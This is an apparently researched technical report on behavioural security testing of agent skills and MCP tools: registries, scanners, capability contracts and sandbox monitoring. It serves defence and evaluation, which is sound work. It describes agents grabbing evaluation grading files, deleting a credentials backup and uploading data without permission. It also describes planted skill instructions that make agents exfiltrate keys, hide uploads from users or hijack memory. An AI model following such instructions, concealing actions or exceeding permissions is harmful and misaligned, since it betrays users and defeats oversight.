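# Standardised behavioural security testing for agent skills and tools

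## Agent skills and tools, and how they are checked today

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through software called an agent harness. The harness gives the model files, programs and permissions, and runs the actions it selects. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenClaw are well-known harnesses. People extend their agents with add-ons written by strangers, such as skills and tools. An agent skill is a package of natural-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a certain kind of task. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as a file search or a payment interface. Both use the agent's permissions, so a harmful one can do damage wherever the agent has access.

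Standardised behavioural security testing would check these add-ons by having an agent use them in an isolated environment. Monitors would record the effects, and the tester would judge the record by a rule that other testers share. Registries, the public sites from which people download skills, mostly check them only by reading the files, or do not check them at all.

### What a skill contains

A typical skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes this file as metadata (a name and a description) followed by instructions for a specific task. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and other material. When an agent uses the skill, it loads the instructions into its context, the text the model works from, and follows them with its own privileges, reading the documents, running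 the scripts and calling other tools as directed.

The description at the top of a skill file states when the skill applies, and scripts and references can load later, while the agent works, according to *SkillScreen* (2026), a paper on screening skills for attacks. Which parts of a skill are used therefore depends on the request. If a user asks only to have one page reformatted, the agent may never use half of the folder, and a tester who makes only that request will miss the same files.

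Registries grew faster than anyone could review them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counted 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, one of the largest registries, on 12 February 2026. Yang and colleagues later found more than four million skill files in its index. They found no scanner at SkillsMP or at skills.rest, another large index. The registry skills.sh shows audits from three outside security companies, and ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, runs several scanners that it chose itself.

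### How a tool differs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface between agents and outside services, and a program that offers tools through it is an MCP server. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, distinguish skills from MCP tools by where the code runs. A skill's scripts run on the user's machine with the user's privileges. The code behind an MCP tool runs on a server that somebody else administers. (Some MCP servers do run locally, and a user can then inspect them much as one would any other program.)

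With a remote server, the user sees only the tool's name, description and answers. There is no package to scan, and the operator can change the code without anyone downloading a new version. A remote tool cannot open files on the user's disk by itself and receives only what the agent sends it. But its answers enter the agent's context, and text planted in an answer can redirect an agent as effectively as text in a skill.

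Skills and tools also work together, since a skill can explain how an agent should use its tools. Liu and colleagues found a skill named Lark Agent that came with a ready-made MCP configuration and login details, which connected anyone who installed the skill to the attacker's workspace. Someone reading the files would have seen a service address and a credential, both normal in a legitimate integration.

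### Between malware scanning and prompt filtering

A hypothetical skill called house-style, which formats business reports, shows why neither of the older kinds of check suits agent skills. Its SKILL.md has four steps: open the document, run the bundled script to correct headings and margins, compare the result with the style guide, and send a copy to a "layout validation service" at a given web address. The script makes only those corrections.

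A malware scanner compares files with known harmful ones and looks for suspicious code. It will correctly pass the script, because the upload exists only as an English sentence, which the agent will carry out with its own network access. A prompt filter looks for text meant to turn a model against its user, but a skill consists of instructions, and the fourth step has the same form as the other three. Neither check covers the facts that determine whether that step is theft: who runs the address, whether formatting needs an outside service, what the document contains, and whether the user knew about the upload. The same step would be a legitimate feature if the publisher ran a real validation service and the description mentioned it.

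Yang and colleagues use a similar example, and they found the same gap in the errors of six real scanners. Fixed rules missed harmful steps written as plain requests, because the files held no command for a rule to match. Scanners built on language models often recognised the harmful instruction but dismissed it, in many cases because the folder contained no code to carry it out. That reasoning suits ordinary software but fails for a skill, because the agent itself carries out the instructions. The scanners also made the opposite error. One blocked clawcall, a skill for making telephone calls, because it sent its access key to the calling service that had issued the key, which is a normal way to log in.

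Liu and colleagues also found most of the problems in natural language. In the skills they confirmed as malicious, SKILL.md files held 84.2% of the 632 problems they labelled, and executable code held 8.5%.

### ClawHavoc and ClawHub's response

OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine and can execute shell commands, handle files and make network requests. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, warned that an attack can spread to essentially the whole system unless the owner isolates OpenClaw. Most OpenClaw users get their skills from ClawHub.

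In February 2026 a campaign known as ClawHavoc came to light there. Attackers had published more than 300 malicious skills disguised as useful ones, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. In the instruction files, they presented a download as a routine setup step. The download was an information stealer that took browser credentials, keychain passwords, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines) and cryptocurrency wallets.

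ClawHub added a way for users to report skills and, in the same month, partnered with VirusTotal, as The Hacker News reported. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packs each new skill into an archive in a fixed way, so that identical files always produce an identical archive, and computes a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis on record, ClawHub uploads the whole archive. Code Insight, a feature that uses Google's Gemini model, then reads SKILL.md and the files it refers to and summarises what they do from a security standpoint. ClawHub automatically approves a "benign" skill, leaves a "suspicious" one available with a warning, and blocks a "malicious" one from download. It rescans all active skills every day.

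The maintainers called the scan "not a silver bullet" because a skill that uses plain language to direct an agent towards harm matches no virus signature, and a carefully written injection appears in no threat database. They told users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

ClawHub has since changed the procedure. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the registry's documentation, now lists two outside scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, whose findings feed OpenClaw's own review system, ClawScan. It no longer lists VirusTotal, which an earlier version included as "telemetry" beside OpenClaw's own analysis. An audit ends in Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. Audits now mainly assess coherence, meaning whether the name, description, requested permissions and actual content fit what a user would reasonably expect. This is a better question than whether the files look dangerous,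 and it is the one that house-style raises. OpenClaw has also released ClawScan as a general program that lets anyone run several scanners, keep the raw evidence and pass it to a judge of their choice.

The evidence still comes from the submitted files, and OpenClaw still says that an audit is no guarantee. Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's public audit reports for about 84,000 skills and found that 45.8% of the skills had a SkillSpector recommendation not to install them. A user can do little with a warning that covers almost half the catalogue. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* reports that researchers got harmful test skills past several deployed scanners in 2026. Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, found a live malicious skill that had passed ClawHub's checks.

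### Reading a skill and running it

Every check in ClawHub's procedure, old or new, is a static scan, which reads a skill's files without running them, using fixed rules or a language model. In a behavioural test, an agent uses the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment that cannot reach real data or systems, and its recorded effects are then assessed. OpenClaw's announcement lists "behavioral analysis" among the benefits of Code Insight, but in the procedure it describes, a model predicts behaviour from the files without running them.

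Static scans and behavioural tests can each catch problems that the other misses. A static scan covers every line of every readable file, including lines that would run only once a year, but it cannot establish whether the agent would follow an instruction or what a downloaded program would do. A behavioural test records the upload of the report and the address it was sent to, even if the files make the upload sound harmless. However, it records only what happened in that run, so if the agent skipped the fourth step of house-style, the record would contain no sign of a problem.

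The usual argument for reading skills instead of running them is that running them takes too much time and computing power. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* covers only a random tenth of SkillsMP because running every skill in its own monitored sandbox was considered infeasible. But the gap in time between reading and running has narrowed. A research system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology needs about two and a half minutes to run one skill, Help Net Security reports. Yang and colleagues measured averages of up to 25 seconds for scanners with fixed rules and between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes for scanners that use a language model. At two and a half minutes each, 85,000 skills would occupy one machine for about 148 days, or a hundred machines for a day and a half. A registry that already pays for language models to read every submission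 could probably afford to run each one once, though not necessarily under many different conditions.

### What happened when researchers ran the suspects

Liu and colleagues make the best-known case for testing skills by running them. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP. None came from ClawHub, so the study is separate from ClawHavoc. They searched the scripts with text patterns for 14 kinds of suspicious behaviour, such as collecting passwords or fetching remote code, and used GPT-5.2 to look for manipulative instructions in the SKILL.md files. They then ran every flagged skill.

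| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from two registries | 98,380 | – |
| Matched a suspicious pattern in the files | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Showed at least one suspicious sign while running | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

Each of the 4,287 candidates ran in its own container, a lightweight sandbox, for at most 60 seconds. Monitors recorded network traffic, file access and system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. The researchers also planted decoys, fake keys that no legitimate program would need to send anywhere. They ran each skill three to five times through its documented entry points, using inputs GPT-5.2 had written to cover typical, unusual and adversarial use. A skill went on to manual review if it sent out a decoy, contacted an undocumented address, unpacked hidden code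 or tried to gain higher privileges. Two of the researchers then separately compared each skill's documentation with its recorded behaviour and read the relevant code. They confirmed a skill as malicious only when both rated it at least probably malicious.

The reviewers confirmed about 3.7% of the flagged skills as malicious, but the study's follow-up suggests that most of the rest were attacks the test runs missed, rather than false alarms from the static scans. The reviewers re-examined a random 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They classed 93.2% as dormant malware, meaning code that waits for a condition that never arose in a 60-second run, such as a date, a production server or administrator rights. They judged another 1.9% to be attacks that need more than one session to unfold, and 4.9% to be legitimate security tools.

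If that figure is accurate, about 3,850 of the candidates were dormant malicious skills. Nearly all the static pattern matches would then have been correct, and the sandbox would have detected about one in 26 malicious skills.

There are two reasons to doubt this result. The label "dormant" seems to rest on reading code that had not run, and Liu and colleagues say static analysis cannot make that kind of judgement reliably. The result is also hard to reconcile with another of their findings. They describe most of the 605 skills that showed runtime signs but failed confirmation as harmless tools, such as credential managers and penetration-testing utilities (programs that security staff use to attack their own systems). Those tools alone would make up more than 7% of the unconfirmed candidates, yet under 5% of the 413 sampled skills were harmless.

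The confirmed cases are also disputed. Yang and colleagues re-examined all 157, counted a skill as malicious only if it showed intent to compromise its user, and accepted 95. They reclassified the rest as benign, as risky but well meant, or as unclear. By their count, the share of flagged skills confirmed as malicious falls to 2.2%. Liu and colleagues point out that the registries removed all 157, but a registry may well delete a doubtful skill out of caution. They also report 99.6% precision for their procedure, meaning that almost everything it calls malicious is malicious. However, they took the malicious skills for that calculation from the same confirmed set, so it cannot reveal errors in the confirmation. One publisher accounts for 85 of the 157, which makes the set less varied than its size suggests.

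Of the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, the researchers ran only a small sample of presumed-harmless ones in the sandbox, for evaluation, so later testing could not catch attacks that the patterns had missed in the rest. The description of the verification step also mentions entry points and generated inputs, but no agent that read SKILL.md and acted on it. If there was none, the runs mainly tested the scripts, although most of the problems in this collection were in the instructions. House-style would then have passed, because its script would have adjusted some margins and no agent would have sent the report anywhere.

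The measurement supports running skills to check them, but for a narrower reason than the 3.7% suggests. Running a skill can reveal that it sends a decoy key to an unknown server, which is evidence that reading the files cannot provide. If a skill does nothing suspicious for a minute, that is only very weak evidence that it is safe.

### The parts of a behavioural test

Liu and colleagues built their procedure to study one snapshot of two registries. It is not enough for a test that ClawHub, SkillsMP and an independent laboratory could each run with comparable results.

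A standardised behavioural test needs a rule that states what a given skill may do. Reviewers cleared four out of five skills that had done something suspicious while running, because the behaviour fitted the skill's purpose, as when a credential manager reads credentials. They relied on their own sense of what each skill was for, but two laboratories would have to use the same written statement. The test also needs an environment realistic enough for an agent to do the advertised task, monitors that detect the effects that matter, and a way to trigger behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, such as on a particular date or on a production server. Three to five tries in a minute will not create those conditions.

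Testers then have to reach a verdict from the record of a run, and a different laboratory using a different agent should reach the same verdict. To measure how often the verdicts are right, testers need a reference set of skills whose labels they can trust, but even two careful teams may not agree on those labels, as the dispute over 157 or 95 shows. Finally, someone must sign a certificate that names the exact version tested and the check it passed, so that a user who sees "Pass" on a registry page knows what passed and when.

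## Defining what a skill may do

Testers need a rule about what each skill may do, because similar behaviour can be acceptable in one skill and not in another. For example, a sandbox monitor might record a program opening a file that holds an access key and then contacting a server. A skill that posts messages through a company's API (the interface through which programs use an online service) does this to log in, but the same behaviour from house-style, which formats reports, is probably theft.

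A capability contract lists the resources, actions and targets that a skill's advertised task requires. A skill fails the test if its recorded effects go beyond the list. The idea comes from the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a program should have only the privileges it needs for its job.

Skills have no such contract today. The closest equivalent is an optional field in the header of SKILL.md where an author can list tools. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, point out that this field grants permission but restricts nothing. In at least one major harness, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user, and every other tool remains available. The author also can't use the field to name a credential.

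### Declared and actual capabilities

In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), Wu, Li and Liu of Palo Alto Networks give a formal notation for comparing a skill's stated behaviour with its actual behaviour. Their method, BIV, uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities in seven groups: network, file system, running programs, environment (settings, often including keys, that the system passes to a program), encoding, credentials, and instruction-level threats such as an order to hide something from the user.

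For a skill s, D(s) is the set of capabilities its metadata declares, and A(s) is the set its code and instructions contain. A(s) minus D(s) gives the undisclosed capabilities. D(s) minus A(s) gives the unused declarations, such as a permission the author copied from a template. If the description of house-style mentions reading files, writing files and running a script, D(s) contains those three capabilities. A(s) contains them too, plus outgoing web traffic, because of the upload in step four.

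According to Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, a shorter account of the method, a skill passes when A(s) fits inside D(s). (The same account also counts an unused declaration as a failure, although a skill with one can still meet that rule.)

Wu and colleagues applied BIV to 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry in early 2026. They found 250,706 deviations of either kind, and 80.0% of the skills had at least one. They classified 163,754 of the deviations by probable cause, attributing 81.1% to oversight, most often documentation errors, and 18.9% to attacks. Of all the skills, 8.8% looked malicious. A mismatch alone is therefore a poor reason to fail a skill, because a registry that rejected every skill with one would lose four-fifths of its catalogue, most of which did not look malicious.

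The capability findings have some human support. Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, checked 150 deviations. In the 122 cases that both could judge, the evidence supported the claimed capability between 87.7% and 97.5% of the time. They did not check the causes assigned to the deviations, and two of the fixed rules for assigning causes probably inflate the share of attacks. One rule classes an undisclosed credential combined with outgoing traffic as credential theft, but BIV does not record where the traffic goes. A skill like clawcall, which sends its key to the service that issued it, could count as an attack if its description left out the key. Another rule classes any instruction-level deviation as hijacking, which largely explains why 96% of instruction-level deviations were classed as adversarial.

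A(s) is also only an estimate of the skill's actual capabilities, because BIV infers it from a static scan of the package and can miss well-hidden code. A behavioural test would replace A(s) with the capabilities observed during runs, but a run may show only a few of the skill's capabilities. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills and found evidence that half could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox.

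Comparing the two sets catches attacks that a model reading the files would judge safe. Wu and colleagues describe a presentation-editing skill that declared only file access. One line in a long script decoded a hidden command, which connected to an outside machine every 30 seconds and gave that machine control of the shell. Two language models judged the skill safe even when given BIV's evidence, one on the grounds that editing presentations required the decoding. A fixed rule about undisclosed capabilities overrode both judgments.

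On a benchmark of 906 skills, BIV detected 93% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmful skills were synthetic. BIV detected 28 of the 44 real ones, while the same model detected 14 when given the files without BIV's evidence.

BIV tests whether a skill declares its capabilities accurately, but that is not enough. If house-style declared outgoing web traffic in general terms, A(s) minus D(s) would be empty no matter who received the reports. A contract has to start from what formatting a report requires, and it has to name specific targets.

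### A contract for a document formatter

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a vocabulary of nine capabilities, each with a target or an amount. The vocabulary is part of a larger scheme in which a skill's level of verification determines how often the harness must ask a person for approval. The harness refuses any capability that a skill's manifest does not list. The right-hand column below shows a contract for house-style written in this vocabulary.

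| Capability | What it covers | Allowed for house-style |
|---|---|---|
| net.egress(host) | Contacting a named host | None |
| fs.read(path) | Reading files under a path | The report that the user names; the skill's own folder |
| fs.write.rev(path) | A write that the harness can undo | A new, formatted copy beside the report |
| fs.write.irrev(path) | Deleting, overwriting or truncating a file | None |
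| tool.invoke(name) | Calling a named tool | The harness's document reader |
| spawn.proc(cmd) | Starting an external program | The bundled formatting script |
| publish(channel) | Posting to an external channel | None |
| pay(token, amount) | Transferring money or other value | None |
| mutate.schema(target) | Changing the structure of a database or configuration | None |

To apply the contract, a tester works out which capability each recorded action needed and looks for it in the right-hand column. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines this "required capability" as the minimum needed to perform the action.

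Uploading the report to the "layout validation service" requires net.egress for the service's host. The contract allows no hosts, so house-style fails if the agent does this, even if the step is worded harmlessly. If the service were genuine and disclosed, the contract could allow only that host, and an upload anywhere else would still fail.

If the script overwrites the original report, house-style also fails. The contract lets it read that file and write a different one.

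Saving the formatted copy should pass, but it might fail under Metere's definitions, which count a write as reversible only if it goes through a buffer from which the harness can roll it back. The bundled script is a separate program and may well write straight to disk, bypassing the buffer. The same harmless write would then pass in one laboratory and fail in another, depending on the harness. A shared test could avoid this by comparing snapshots of the sandbox's files before and after the run, and treating a write as destructive only if earlier content is missing afterwards.

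The vocabulary also lacks a way to specify which data may go to which host, which matters for the API client. The client's contract would permit reading a key file and contacting the API's host. If it also permitted a second host, say for error reports, nothing in the contract would stop the client from sending the key there. BIV traces data from a source to an exit but doesn't identify the destination. Metere's terms do identify it, but not the data being sent. A contract needs lines that link specific data to a permitted destination, such as "this key may go only to this host".

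*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection hand-written contracts give. Two of the researchers independently wrote permission lists for harmless skills and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then added attacks to those skills, ran them on three agents, and blocked actions that needed an unlisted permission. In one attack, which closely resembled the fourth step of house-style, a skill for editing Word documents told the agent to run a "backup" script that posted the document to the attacker's server. The skill's permission list did not include posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

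Across all the runs, however, attacks that blended into a skill's normal steps still succeeded 20.7% of the time, down from 35.3% without the lists. Some of these attacks presumably used permissions that the skill needed anyway, since Pan and colleagues conclude that certain high-risk permissions should be limited to specified targets. The lists also interfered with legitimate tasks. One of the agents, Codex CLI, completed 32 of 41 with the lists, down from 40 without them.

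### The behaviours a suite should check

Each contract covers only one skill, so a test suite also needs a common list of behaviours to look for, so that different laboratories install the same monitors. Most of these behaviours have a legitimate counterpart, and the contract has to distinguish between them.

| Behaviour | Example of a violation | Legitimate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | A formatter reads an SSH key | An API client reads its own key |
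| Data sent out | A report goes to an undisclosed host | A translation skill sends text to the service it names |
| Writes and deletions out of scope | A clean-up skill deletes a backup | It deletes the temporary files that the user pointed to |
| Code fetched and run | A setup step runs a program from an unknown site | A skill installs a fixed version of a declared package |
| Persistence | A skill adds a command that runs at every login | A reminder skill schedules a job at the user's request |
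| Changes to the agent's memory or to other skills | A skill stores a standing order in the agent's memory | A note-taking skill saves a preference on request |
| Hidden instructions to the agent | Metadata orders the agent to use the skill for every question | Instructions stay within the advertised task |
| Acts concealed from the user | The agent leaves an upload out of its summary, as instructed | The agent leaves out routine technical detail |
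| Misleading tool description | A "read-only" tool deletes records | A description simplifies how the tool works |
| Tool output that carries instructions | A weather report tells the agent to send a file | An error message names the field to correct |

Each published list covers part of this. Metere's nine terms do not cover the agent's memory, concealment, or a key held in an environment variable, although Metere presents the list as a minimum that others can extend. Pan and colleagues include login scripts, scheduled jobs, stored secrets, text loaded into the agent's context and changes to the agent's own permission settings. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills*, group their security probes into abnormal behaviour, permission boundaries and sensitive data, and relate these groups to a list of agent risks from the security organisation OWASP.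 They leave memory poisoning for a later version.

A contract should list the packages a skill may download, their versions and the sites they come from, because a ban on all downloads would fail many ordinary skills. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declared a dependency on outside software, and 2,830 of them left the version of at least one dependency open. The code those skills run may therefore change even if their own files stay the same.

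Concealment is harder to detect than a read or a write because a tester has to compare the log with what the agent told the user. Wu and colleagues describe a real messaging skill whose metadata contained instructions to use it for all user questions and never to use the function for asking the user a question. The skill then silently passed every interaction through a background script. A monitor would record a script running, but many skills run scripts, so the tester also needs the user's request and the agent's reply to detect the violation.

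A tester cannot observe what a remote tool's server does with the data it receives, so the contract can cover only what the agent sends, what comes back, and what the agent does next. These checks matter for skills too, because a skill that calls an MCP service can inherit that service's risks, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Who writes the contract

A skill's author knows it best but also has the most to gain from describing it falsely. Among the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 listed any tools. Of those lists, 59% left out something the skill's files could do, 39% included something the files did not need, and 22% matched the files. Some lists had both errors. The figures come from a scanner that Metano Labs built and operates. Three of the paper's five authors work there, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner.

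If contracts were enforced, authors would probably declare too many capabilities rather than too few. The present field restricts nothing, so an author loses nothing by leaving a capability out. Mobile platforms and browsers did enforce permissions, and Pandey and colleagues note that developers there typically asked for more than they needed. If skills failed for exceeding their contracts, cautious authors and attackers would both write broad contracts.

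A tester can check whether a declaration is too broad by removing permissions. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method for testing coding agents' rule files. It runs a task with all the requested permissions, then repeats it with each permission removed in turn, leaving the instructions unchanged. If the result still passes its functional tests, the task did not need the missing permission. The method takes an extra run for every permission, and its results hold only for the tasks tried. For example, a permission that house-style needed only for password-protected reports would look unnecessary if no test included one.

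A language model could write contracts instead, which would suit a registry that receives thousands of uploads. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces AuthBench, a benchmark for a similar ability. A model reads a task and states which files the agent may read, write or execute. The benchmark has 120 tasks with human-reviewed permission labels. According to the summary in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models left out permissions that the tasks needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. In a contract, a missing permission makes a harmless skill fail the test, and an extra one lets an attack pass. Telling the model to be stricter would reduce the number of extra permissions but increase the number of missing ones.

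Different models also give different answers. When Wu and colleagues had two models from other companies check a sample of BIV's capability claims, one upheld 73.7% and the other 48.5%. A model that reads the whole package also reads the attacker's explanations, as the presentation-editing skill shows. It would be safer to give the model only the public description, which is what the user relied on.

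Fixed profiles would remove most of this variation. A registry could publish one for each type of skill, for example "document formatter: read the named document, write a copy, no network". A skill's author could not widen the profile, and every laboratory would test against the same one. Many skills would fit a very narrow profile. Pan and colleagues read 1,260 skills and found that 476 contained no explicit instruction to act on a file, program, network service or other resource.

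Other skills do too many things for this to work. One, web-app-creator, reads public web pages, calls an MCP tool, installs packages, uses cloud services, edits source code and runs servers. A profile broad enough for that skill would permit almost any attack. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found similar coarseness in a Microsoft scale, which gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests) and one that reaches 11.

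*Incomparable Minima* also questions whether each task has a single smallest set of privileges. House-style could correct headings with a local script or a hosted formatting service. The script needs permission to start a program, the service needs permission to connect to the network, and neither permission includes the other. Two competent laboratories could therefore write different minimal contracts for the same task, and their results would be comparable only if they used the same published contract.

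*SkillScope* (2026) defines excess privilege relative to the user's prompt, so the same action can be proper in one run and excessive in another. If a user asks house-style only to list the formatting errors, writing a new copy is excessive, even though the contract above allows it. The contract can partly address this by leaving blanks for the request to fill, as it already does with "the report that the user names".

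Vague requests remain a problem, because the agent has to guess their limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish, some project files and an old backup of credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup, with no attacker involved. If a skill had been loaded, a tester might have blamed it for the agent's own mistake. Testers should therefore state the scope of each test request and also run it without the skill.

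A workable procedure would probably combine all three sources. The registry would start from a narrow profile for the type of skill. The author could ask for additions, each with a named target and a reason that users can read, and a model could flag any addition the public description does not support. A person would then decide. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a registry or an independent assessor could derive a capability profile from the package and sign it for that exact version, though they have not built this. Their profile would help the reviewer but could not serve as the contract, because it would describe everything the files can do, including the upload in house-style. Somebody would still have to decide whether formatting a report needs an outside server.

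### Harms that no capability list covers

A skill that compares insurance policies might always favour the company that paid its author, even though it only reads the policies and answers the question, as its contract allows. House-style could likewise change a sales figure while correcting the margins. Metere acknowledges this kind of gap in the check that accompanies the vocabulary. The check matches actions and targets, so harmful content in an approved file passes.

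The Lark Agent skill connected its users to the attacker's workspace. If that workspace was on the ordinary Lark service, a contract that named only Lark's host would have allowed the connection, because only the account was wrong. Contracts for online services should therefore name accounts as well as hosts.

BIV's list of causes includes misinformation and the manipulation of users, and the financial, destructive and social-engineering categories together made up less than 1% of the classified deviations. But BIV cannot show how common such harms are, because it starts from capability mismatches, and a skill can give slanted advice without one.

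A tester can add a content check for some of these harms. A formatter should leave words and numbers unchanged, so comparing the text before and after would reveal the altered sales figure. Advice has no original to compare it with. A tester could swap the names of two insurers and see whether the recommendation depends on the name or the terms of the policy, but testers would have to design a separate check for each subject on which skills give advice.

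## Running a skill in a sandbox and recording its effects

Under its contract, house-style may read one report and write one formatted copy, but may not contact outside hosts. To check whether it keeps to these limits, a tester has an agent use it to format a report in a sandbox, then compares the recorded effects with the contract.

### One run from start to finish

The tester first builds the environment, usually a container or a virtual machine. A container shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, while a virtual machine has its own, which makes it harder for a malicious program to break out. For house-style, the environment needs a report, a style guide and something a formatter should leave alone, such as a fake SSH key. Other skills also need stand-ins for outside services. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of agent harnesses, uses local imitations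 of email, messaging and payment services, so a test can record an agent's payment without any real money moving.

Every run should begin from the same state, because a file or saved memory left over from one run could change the next. A simple method, described in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), is to save a snapshot of a clean virtual machine and return to it before each test. The environment should also hide how the test works. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran agents on benchmark tasks and found that one model had opened the grading files in six of the 27 tasks it always passed. A malicious skill could look for a list of decoys in the same way.

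Next, the tester installs the skill and records its hash, so that the result applies to one exact set of files. The monitors should already be running, because installing a package can itself run code, and ClawHavoc's attackers disguised their download as a setup step. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), the usual commands for installing an MCP server run its code with all the user's permissions, during installation and at every later start.

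The agent then gets an ordinary request, such as "put the quarterly report into house style". Bühler and colleagues gave an agent a citation-checking task and a skill with 14 files. In three runs with the same model, the agent used only one or two of them and passed all nine of the task's tests each time. A tester should therefore log which of the skill's files the agent opened.

The monitors keep four kinds of record during the run. The right-hand column shows what each would contain if the agent carried out all four steps of house-style.

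| Record | What it covers | House-style |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Commands and requests that the agent issued | The agent read SKILL.md, ran the formatting script and ran an upload command |
| System calls | Programs started, files opened and connections made by every process | The upload program opened the formatted report and connected to an outside address |
| Network traffic | Hosts contacted, amounts sent and, if decrypted, the contents | Data about the size of the report went to the "layout validation service" |
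| File changes | Differences between the start and the end of the run | One new document appeared, and the original stayed the same |

Each of these records has gaps. Tool calls don't show what happens inside a script. A comparison of files misses anything a program only read, or created and then deleted. Network records usually show where encrypted data went but not what it was. SandyClaw, a commercial skill sandbox from Permiso Security, decrypts traffic inside the sandbox for this reason, according to *Trust Me, Import This* (2026). The monitors also have to follow every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly. This is harder when an agent launches its own containers, because the operating system lists their processes under a different parent.

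Finally, the tester compares the record with the contract. The record for House-style includes contact with a host, which its contract does not allow, so the skill fails if it caused that contact. Agents sometimes contact hosts without permission even when no skill is involved. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had uploaded data to a public text-sharing site without permission, just to get a web address it could cite. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by running each task with and without the skill and discarding the effects that occur both times.

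If the agent never reached the fourth step, house-style has not passed. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) uses a separate outcome, "inconclusive", when the agent refused, ran out of time or missed the suspicious part of the skill, or when the monitoring was incomplete.

### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

Reading the agent's log or asking the agent what it did does not reliably reveal a skill's effects, though either would be much simpler than recording them. Bühler and colleagues show this with a modified version of the citation skill. They added one instruction telling the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploaded the user's private SSH keys to an outside server and then performed the expected citation check. The agent's log contained only one command, which had finished successfully, while the system calls showed an upload program opening the private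 key and connecting to drop.example.net.

The agent had not lied, because its only information was that it had run a script. An agent's log records actions one at a time and omits what happens within each. In a harmless run of the same task, a single action made 35 connections to a bibliographic database. Some model providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, so the tester cannot see why the agent took the actions in the log.

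An agent can also report things that never happened. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking the log of a mock mail server instead of asking a model whether it sent an email. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), the mock services run outside the agent's sandbox and log every request, so a skill that altered files in the sandbox could not easily alter the log.

The tester should still keep the agent's summary of what it did, since that is what the user would have read. A skill that tells the agent to leave an upload out of the summary deceives the user, and a tester can discover this only by comparing the summary with the system's records.

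### How SkillDetonate traces a stolen credential

Ji, Xu and colleagues built SkillDetonate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and describe it in *Cloak and Detonate* (2026). It runs an unmodified agent in a container, records operating-system events and applies fixed rules to them, rather than asking a model whether the skill is malicious.

A skill can write new instructions while it runs. For example, a script might unpack a second Markdown file with further instructions for the agent, and a test that followed only the original SKILL.md would miss their effects. SkillDetonate therefore treats all files that came with the skill, and any the skill later creates in its own folder, as part of the skill. When a new instruction file appears there, SkillDetonate passes its text to the agent in the same session, and the agent is meant to follow it as if it had been in the download.

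SkillDetonate also controls what the agent and its programs can read by passing every file request through a layer. For the skill's own files, the layer returns the real contents. For files the tester has listed as sensitive, such as SSH keys, it returns a marker such as #data7 without reading the real contents. For any other file, it reports that the file does not exist.

Suppose that a version of house-style told the agent to read the user's cloud credentials "to find the company's region" and to pass them to the layout service. SkillDetonate would follow the theft like this:

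1. The agent opens the credentials file. The file layer returns #data7 and records which file the marker stands for.
2. The marker enters the model's context. A monitor cannot observe how a model combines the text it has read, but this model has only ever seen #data7. If it writes a command that contains #data7, the value must have come from the credentials file.
3. The command saves the marker in a settings file, and a script compresses and encrypts that file. A search of the result would no longer find "#data7". SkillDetonate relies on the system calls instead. It treats every file that a process writes after reading sensitive data as sensitive too.
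4. An upload program reads the encrypted file and connects to the layout service. The service is not on the list of trusted hosts, so SkillDetonate reports a leak.

This report comes from the confidentiality rule, under which data from a sensitive file must not reach a host outside the trusted list. The other rule protects integrity and applies once the agent has read the skill. From then on, the skill may cause writes only in permitted folders and may not install, download or run a program from an untrusted source.

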